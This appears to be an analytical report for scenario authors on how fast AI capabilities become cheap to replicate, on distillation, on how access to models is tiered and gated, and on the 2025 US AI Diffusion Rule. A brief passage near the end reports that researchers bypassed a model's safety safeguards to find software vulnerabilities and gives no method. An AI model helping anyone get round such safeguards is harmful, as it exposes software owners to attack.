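| $1 million | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| $10 million | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| $100 million | 80 | 90 | 100 |

Through the access effect, the cost of reaching a score of 80 falls from $100 million today to $10 million in a year and $1 million in two years. But by then a developer with $100 million reaches 100, still 20 points ahead of a developer with $1 million.

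In practice the leader's advantage could grow or shrink. Leaders raise their budgets, as OpenAI did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. They also keep many of their best methods private, so these spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them or another company finds them independently. Followers also make discoveries. DeepSeek trained V3 with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

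A leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader can gain almost nothing from further improvement and everyone else can catch up. The same is true of a capability tier defined by a fixed, achievable task, because performance beyond the pass mark doesn't count.

### The time until a budget suffices

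Suppose a capability costs *C* today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r<sup>t</sup>*. Setting this equal to a budget *B* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*).

A capability that costs $100 million to replicate comes within a $1 million budget in 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, and in 2 years if they fall tenfold. If costs fall by a factor of *r* a year and the budget grows by a factor of *g*, the ratio of cost to budget falls by a factor of *r* × *g* a year. With costs falling threefold a year, a developer whose budget doubles every year would wait 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

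Most estimates of training efficiency count operations, so estimating a cost in money also requires accounting for hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a 1.41-fold annual gain. Multiplying this by a threefold annual gain in training efficiency gives an *r* of about 4.2 and shortens the wait to 3.2 years.

Two of their examples already reflect improvements in both hardware and algorithms. The cost of the image classifier from the start of this report fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years, which gives an *r* of at least 3.8. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, which gives an *r* of 3.2.

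The formula gives the date when a budget *B* covers a cost *C*, which may be well before anyone spends the money. If *C* is the cost of the final run, *B* has to exclude the money the developer needs for experiments and staff.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

Researchers estimate *r* for training in three main ways. They can find the least compute used to reach a given score at different dates. They can also fit a statistical model to the scores, compute and release dates of many AI models, or run experiments with old and new methods.

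Ho and colleagues took the statistical approach in 2024, comparing 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of about 2.7 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) rounds it to 3, gives a wider range based on newer data, and includes Ho's own guess of 10.

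The lowest central estimate here comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the highest from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The experiments come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). The last column applies the formula to each estimate and leaves out cheaper hardware.

| Source | Method | *r* | Range | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
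|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Progress at fixed data and model size | 1.6 | Not given | 9.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1 | Not given | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
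| MIRI | Least compute at each capability level | 60 | Not given | 1.1 |

Ho's 80% interval for the wait is 1.2 to 6.6 years, so a scenario author shouldn't use a single value of *r* from this table.

The estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach holds the training data fixed, while Ho thinks that better data may account for most of the improvement. MIRI's method uses only models that reached some capability level with less training compute than any earlier model, then weights the levels by judgement. If some of those models learned from a larger one, the method leaves out the larger model's compute. This makes sense for a follower who can learn from a leader's model, but it understates how much compute someone would need to train the same model alone.

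Comparing individual models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, *r* would be 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million. The statistical models have problems too. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

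### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small Transformers, the design underlying most current language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

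They then extrapolated the results to the larger runs of 2023. They estimated that better methods had made training at that scale about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, but had made runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP perhaps only 20 times more efficient. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale.

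This suggests that *r* may fall as a capability becomes cheaper to replicate. Each improvement makes the necessary run smaller, so later improvements that work best at large scale save less. The example's estimate of 4.2 years would then be too short.

Past rates of efficiency growth may also be a poor guide because they depend on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern Transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers of the same size. A company copying a 2026 capability gains nothing from the switch to Transformers, because the original developer was already using them.

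Ho takes this argument seriously but points out that the experiments went no higher than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and didn't test improvements in data. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers with limited compute might look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap on training compute might therefore slow the fall in costs considerably, but it wouldn't necessarily stop it.

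### How fast use is getting cheaper

The price of running a model (inference) is easier to observe because companies publish it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value.

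They also separated the causes of the fall in price. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They therefore measured the fall for open-weight models alone, then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year from better methods, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on graduate-level science questions. Someone with their own copy of a model benefits from better methods and cheaper hardware, but not from price competition between suppliers.

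Price declines differ greatly between capability tiers. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, but it compared prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of reaching about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. In a newer estimate from September 2026, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI put the yearly fall in the price of AI at 13-fold.

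Meanwhile, the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A scenario that describes AI as "affordable" therefore has to specify the tier. For an absolute tier, the formula works as it does for training. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each in October 2026, which would fall to $100 in 1.4 years at an *r* of 5 or in 11 months at an *r* of 13.

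### What runs on a gaming computer

If a model fits on a home computer, the user doesn't need to rent hardware or get anyone's approval. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

In the paper's data, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on the science questions in July 2025. The first frontier model in the data to score at least that was OpenAI's o1, with 75% in December 2024, so the lag was a little over seven months.

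Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The finding dates from 2025, but in late October 2026 Epoch's page on open-weight models still listed it as the latest on consumer hardware. An author could use 6 to 12 months as a starting point but should label it as a 2025 result, especially since the leading open-weight models have grown far too large for a consumer graphics card.

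### Copying through distillation

Strictly, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. A company using a rival's API usually sees only the finished text, but people also call training on that text distillation.

The data needed to distil a model can be cheap. Epoch AI estimated in April that developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, these amounts would cost $40,000 and $1 million, excluding the cost of training a model on them.

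How much of the capability comes across depends on the skill and on the size of the copy. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, with these results:

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy with 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy with 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

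Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. In the formula, this is a one-off reduction in *C*. If distillation cut the cost of a $100 million capability to $20 million, a developer with a $1 million budget would wait 2.7 years instead of 4.2 at an *r* of 3. The author would have to check that *r* doesn't already include gains from distilled models, or the saving would be counted twice.

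Followers can copy ideas as well as outputs. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months of learning the outlines of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute but scored 80.3% against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Whether the team replicated the capability depends on where the author sets the tier.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accused the companies of taking billions of tokens from American models, hiding their requests behind intermediaries, and sharing subscriptions among teams.

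China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations were groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. This reply addresses the charge of wrongdoing but not how much money the Chinese companies saved.

Several researchers doubt that distillation matters as much as the agencies claim. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the major gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He suspects that Chinese companies use distillation mainly because it is far cheaper than hiring human experts, which they could do instead. If so, stopping distillation would raise their costs without preventing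 them from replicating the capability. His own company, Zyphra, also distils other models.

Some of the advisory's details also look doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1 appeared, so it could only have helped with later versions. They also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have any effect.

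Distillation could still make particular skills much cheaper to replicate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, with massive gains possible where a company has no training process of its own. A coder should record the replication cost with and without access to a teacher model, because a leading developer can keep its best model in-house or sell it only to selected customers.

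### When spending moves from training to use

The cost of the main training run is becoming a less reliable guide to what a capability costs. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more into post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Companies publish too little about post-training for anyone to reliably estimate how fast its costs are falling.

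Post-training also moves some of the cost to the user, because it teaches models to reason for longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher, compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On these figures, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the data too limited to support that conclusion and expects that better training methods have since improved the returns. But it agrees that spending more on inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve.

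A developer can also shift costs the other way. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that spending 10 to 100 times more compute on training can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The cheapest way to replicate a capability therefore depends on how often the newcomer will use it:

total cost = training cost + number of tasks × cost per task.

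Suppose one model costs $1 million to train and $10 per completed task, and another costs $30 million to train and $1 per task. The first is cheaper for anyone who needs fewer than about 3.2 million completed tasks. A criminal group planning a thousand attacks would choose the first model and pay about $1 million. A company serving ten million requests would pay $40 million with the second model or $101 million with the first.

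## Classifying access regimes

Anthropic charges the same price for two versions of its best model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but sells only Fable to everyone. An organisation that wants Mythos has to apply and pass a check. Cost estimates don't capture this barrier, so a scenario set also needs to record the access regime as a categorical variable, with named types such as "vetted customers only" as its values.

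### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges access regimes in six levels, following a review of systems that developers announced from 2018 to 2022.

| Level | What it means | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nobody outside the developer, or outside one team within it, can use any part of the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks in between | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
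| Hosted | People use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface | ChatGPT |
| API | Other software can send requests to the model, and some developers also allow fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | People can download the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everyone can download the weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

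These levels don't separate when a system is released, how people access it and who may use it. Staged release describes timing, and a staged system eventually moves to another level, as GPT-2 did when it became downloadable. Solaiman treats gating, which means choosing who may use a system, as a separate decision. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download, so "API" could mean a service for ten approved hospitals or one for anybody with a payment card.

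A system's place on the gradient also doesn't show whether people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes releasing a system from making it accessible, which also depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the system is for a given person (for example, whether it works well in their language). Anyone could download DeepSeek's V3 model, but running it at the recommended setting required about $256,000 of graphics chips. DeepSeek's API charged $1.10 per million output tokens. A small clinic would have found the API far more accessible, although it is less open on the gradient.

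Most of these obstacles belong to other variables, such as the cost of using a model or the skills of the population. The access regime should cover only the rules that developers and governments set.

### Who, what and when

A coder can avoid the mixing by answering three questions separately:

- **Who may use the system?** It could be the developer's staff, a government, vetted organisations or the general public.
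- **What do they receive?** It could be a narrow set of outputs, full answers, the option to fine-tune, the weights, or the weights with the training data and code.
- **When do they get it?** Each group needs its own start date, and an end date if access stops.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 show why "who" and "what" need separate answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. The difference is in the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send cybersecurity queries flagged by Fable's safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5. Organisations with legitimate work in these fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

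For most purposes, the public has the same model as the vetted organisations. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 75.3%. For hacking, the public gets something closer to Opus 4.8. Anyone who recorded a single access regime for "Anthropic's best model" would be wrong about one of these abilities, so the regime has to refer to a capability tier.

Some customers have only partial, indirect access to Mythos. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run an earlier version, Mythos 5, inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, these customers receive only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a suggested fix. The model refuses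 requests for help with stealing data.

OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, called Daybreak, but it restricts a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, which is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected customers in the programme's Red tier, and that OpenAI plans to extend it to the whole tier. Because OpenAI trained this version further, a coder shouldn't assume that Astra would be equally good at hacking with its safeguards off.

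Licences can also limit the use of open-weight models. Some allow research but not commercial use. Alibaba released its smaller Qwen2 models under permissive licences and its larger ones under more restrictive licences. Solaiman and colleagues note that customised licences can be hard to enforce. A licence limit therefore matters in a scenario about which companies can sell AI services, because an established company would probably obey it. Someone coding a scenario about criminals can treat the weights as unrestricted.

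The table codes these cases as of early December 2026.

| System | Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General public | Answers, with strong safeguards for cyber and biology | Since 9 November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Answers, with fewer safeguards | Since 9 November 2026 |
| Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security | Customers of the product | Flaws in their own code and suggested fixes | By early December 2026 |
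| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected vetted organisations | Answers, with the model tuned for security work | Since 5 November 2026 |
| Qwen2, larger models | General public | Weights, with licence limits | Since 2024 |
| Qwen2, smaller models | General public | Weights, with a permissive licence | Since 2024 |
| GPT-J | General public | Weights, training data and code | Since 2021 |
| Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developers' staff | Depends on the developer's internal rules | No public release date |

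### How one regime changed in four months

Anthropic's Mythos-class models passed through most of these categories between March and July 2026.

| Date | Who had access | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | An unreleased model |
| 7 April | A small number of partners | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5 |
| 9 June | A small number of partners | Mythos 5 |
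| 12 June | No customers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended |
| By 30 June | Some US organisations | Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Fable 5 |

In March the model was fully closed, and outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post (Fortune, 2026). The public got the general ability of a Mythos-class model about nine weeks after the first partners did, but still doesn't have its full cyber ability, because safeguards block much of it.

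The suspension in June began with a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The legal rule therefore differed greatly from actual access, and a coder needs to record both. Because the order excluded some of the company's own employees, even "developer's staff" was too broad a category for those weeks.

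Unusually, access then returned first for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained it before the public regained Fable 5. Other Anthropic models stayed available throughout, presumably including Mythos Preview for the partners who already had it.

### Withholding a result instead of a model

A developer can also restrict access to what a model has discovered. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

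In July, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system in use, which probably explains the different treatment.

A finding needs its own row because it spreads differently from a model. Someone who learns the method may no longer need the model that found it, and Anthropic could not revoke that knowledge by closing an account. Other researchers can also make similar discoveries independently, since both companies found weaknesses separately. For the December findings, "who" is some of the companies' staff, the US government and anyone it has told. "What" is the full finding for them and only the existence of weaknesses for everyone else. "When" is unknown because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

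### When regimes have an order

Some regimes are clearly more open than others. Let *A*(*p*, *t*) be everything that person *p* can do with a capability on date *t* under regime *A*. Then

*A* is at least as open as *B* if *B*(*p*, *t*) ⊆ *A*(*p*, *t*) for every *p* and *t*.

This means that nobody loses any access by moving from *B* to *A*. Publishing a model's weights while keeping its API open meets this condition, as does offering Mythos to vetted organisations in addition to Fable for everyone. The Take-Off scenario, in which the public waits about six months for the newest systems, is more open than a world where the public never gets them.

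Many pairs of access regimes can't be ranked by openness. For example, one model might be free for government bodies and closed to everyone else, while an equally capable one is sold to anyone for $1 million a year. A bank can use only the second, and a small public clinic can use only the first. A shopkeeper can't use either. A subsidy would give the shopkeeper access to the expensive model, but opening up the government-only one would take a change of policy. Scoring both regimes as 2 out of 5 would hide these differences.

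If the state buys the expensive model for its clinics, the public regime becomes at least as open as the other for everyone, so the two can be ranked. A coder therefore has to check whom each regime would exclude before ranking them.

An author can also rank regimes for one purpose. Solaiman's levels work well for ranking how much an outside researcher can inspect, except that staged release has no fixed place. A hosted model allows the least inspection, an API allows more, and weights allow more still. In a ranking by how many defenders can look for flaws in their software, a free hosted model could rank above weights that only a large company can run.

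### Arguments for wider and narrower access

According to Solaiman, one of the most prominent arguments for wider access is that it keeps power from concentrating in the few companies able to build these systems. Wider access also makes outside scrutiny easier. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who hand-picks experts may overlook contributions that nobody foresaw.

Vetting has a similar drawback in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A small hospital may face the same attackers as a large bank but is less likely to have the staff to apply for access.

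The case for narrower access is that the developer keeps control of the model, which it would give up by publishing the weights, and that defenders can start before attackers. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) states that some of the organisations in the company's restricted programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. This is the best evidence for staged access so far, although it comes from participants and the company that sells the model, and the figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

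Access restrictions can fail. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Users of gated services can also share their logins.

How much a restriction achieves depends largely on what people can do without the restricted model. The US government suspended Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented very little misuse of this kind while cutting off every customer. The same reasoning supports tight limits on an ability that no other model has. I think the case for narrow access is strongest just after a capability appears and weakens as rival models gain it.

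### A coding sheet

Each row of the sheet covers one group of users and one thing they receive. The example is Mythos 5.2.

| Field | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | A tier defined in advance | Finding flaws in software |
| Who | Developer's staff, named governments, vetted organisations, general public | Vetted organisations |
| What | Selected outputs, answers, fine-tuning, weights with licence limits, weights without them, weights with data and code, a finding | Answers |
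| Safeguards | Full, reduced, none, unknown | Reduced |
| When | Start date and end date | 9 November 2026, no end date |
| Place and nationality | Countries or citizens that the rules exclude | Unknown |
| Who sets the rule | Developer, government by order, government by request | Developer |
| Actual access | Same as the rule, or how it differs | Same |
| Evidence | Developer's page, press report, inference | Developer's page |

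The field that records who sets the rule matters because the same restriction can have different causes. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company can reverse its own restriction the next day, but it has to wait for the government to lift an order.

In mixed cases, each regime should have its own row, and the rows should never be averaged. If a scenario needs a single value, it should come from the row for the people the scenario is about. A scenario about criminals should use the row for the general public with safeguards on, unless there is evidence that criminals can get past them. A leak should be recorded as an event with its own date, because the developer's rules have not changed even though many more people hold the model.

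**Regional blocks.** Each country in the scenario should be coded separately, and the coding should distinguish rules about location from rules about nationality. A French citizen living in Boston would lose access under a ban on foreign nationals but keep it under a block on users outside the United States. If a rule depends on a country's place in an official list, the entry should include the list and its date. If people can easily evade a block, for example by going through an intermediary, the sheet should still record the block as the rule and note the evasion under actual access.

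When access is withdrawn, the coder adds an end date instead of deleting the row, and starts a new row if access returns. A quarterly series uses the regime that held on most days of the quarter. Fable 5 was on sale for only a few days before its suspension, so the second quarter of 2026 counts as partner-only for Mythos-class models. The third quarter counts as public. Removing model weights from a website stops only new downloads, so the row for people who already have copies has no end date.

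## Sorting countries into tiers, as the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule did

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world's countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the rule in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. Scenario authors can still learn a lot from the rule because it gave each country a named group, a quantity of hardware and a date.

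### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Every country not in the other two groups | Licences up to a national cap |
| Bottom | Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | The bureau presumes it will refuse |

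The bureau put a country in the top group if its government had taken steps to stop buyers from passing chips on, and if its firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Two coders could easily disagree about the second condition, but not about which countries are on a published list. The list put ten EU members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one, so a scenario that treats the EU as a single actor couldn't use these groups unchanged.

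The rule grouped companies by their own location and by where their ultimate parent was based. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore counted as Chinese. The bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

### The unit and the national cap

The rule counted total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

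Each middle-group country could install up to 790 million TPP in total, or roughly 50,000 H100s, under licence over the whole period from 2025 to the end of 2027. The bureau would normally approve applications until a country reached the cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s.

Small orders needed no licence, and one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. These orders did not count towards the national cap, because the bureau counted only licensed chips. Ten buyers who used the full exception in each of the three years would have received 807 million TPP, which is more than the cap.

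### Separate limits for approved companies

Companies could also apply to become "validated end users", which required them to meet strict security standards and report on their chips twice a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sent to these companies did not count towards the national cap either.

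A company from the top group could get a universal authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom group. It could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the top group, and at most 7% in any one middle-group country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in Singapore, more than Singapore's basic cap.

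Other companies outside the bottom group could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country. Their limit rose on a fixed schedule from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. The bureau set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

The table shows how long the chips in each allowance would take to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for the rule's control on model weights. The times are illustrative and assume one cluster of H100s running 16-bit operations at 40% of top speed.

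| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders for a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National cap | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| National cap after full assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One nationally validated company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 11 days |

A country that pooled its whole cap could thus have trained a very large model in two months. Validated companies had more chips, but the regulation's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), barred them from training a model covered by the weight control in a middle-group country without permission.

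The company schedule also gives a rough way to convert a country's chip cap into a lag in months. The schedule passed the cap of 790 million TPP in spring 2025, so on the bureau's assumptions the largest training clusters had reached that size about a year earlier. A country with its whole cap in one cluster would have been about one year behind in spring 2025 and nearly three years behind by early 2027, because the cap stayed fixed while the largest clusters grew. This is a lag in cluster size, which may differ from the lag in capability.

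### A weight control tied to open models

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bureau would normally refuse a licence to companies from outside the top group. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

The rule exempted open weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the moment. Among the benefits, it mentioned safety research by outsiders and small companies' products, such as translation tools.

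The best open-weight model could also raise the threshold for closed ones. Let *C* be the operations used to train a closed model, and *N* the number needed to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published methods. The control applied only if

*C* ≥ max(10<sup>26</sup>, *N*).

If a developer published a model that would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, the control would no longer cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download.

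However, the formula compares operations, and the bureau noted that closed developers had private methods that got more capability from the same compute, so the closed model in the example might lose its protection while still being better than the open one. A scenario author could avoid this by comparing ECI scores instead. If the control had covered every closed model that scored above the best open-weight model, it would have stopped covering GPT-5 Pro on 20 April 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K2.6. Each closed model would have stayed under control for about as long as open-weight developers took to match it.

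The rule also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of them on unpublished outputs from a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would therefore count as at least 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and need a licence. But a developer could avoid the control by publishing the model's weights.

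### The case for the rule and the objections

The bureau argued that any export of advanced models, or the means to build them, increased the risk that hostile states would get them. It also wanted to give reliable foreign companies enough chips to find uses that US firms would miss, and to let US developers build abroad. Spreading the technology in stages would give people time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and largest clusters spread worldwide. This is close to Toner's argument for adaptation buffers.

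Industry and US partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The uniform cap, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff singled out in *The Parting Blow*, was an obvious target. India and Malta were both in the middle group, so each would have had the same cap of 50,000 H100s, or about one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. The Trump administration, which took office a week after the bureau released the rule, said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

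The Biden administration's case for the rule partly answered these complaints. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that governments could double their caps by aligning their export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Large countries could also host several validated companies, each with its own limit. People everywhere could still use American models through an API, since the rule placed no new restrictions on API access.

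These answers address chip quantities better than they address diplomacy. India could have acquired far more than 50,000 chips, but its companies would have needed American approval, while French companies would not. The caps never applied, so it is unknown whether they would have slowed the spread of AI or sent buyers to other suppliers.

### From rescission to the rules of late 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement but gave no timetable, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes. Instead of country caps, it issued guidance that made companies more responsible for checking their customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

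The unenforced rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, which caused confusion. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever it was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. If there was one, Chinese subsidiaries abroad may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence.

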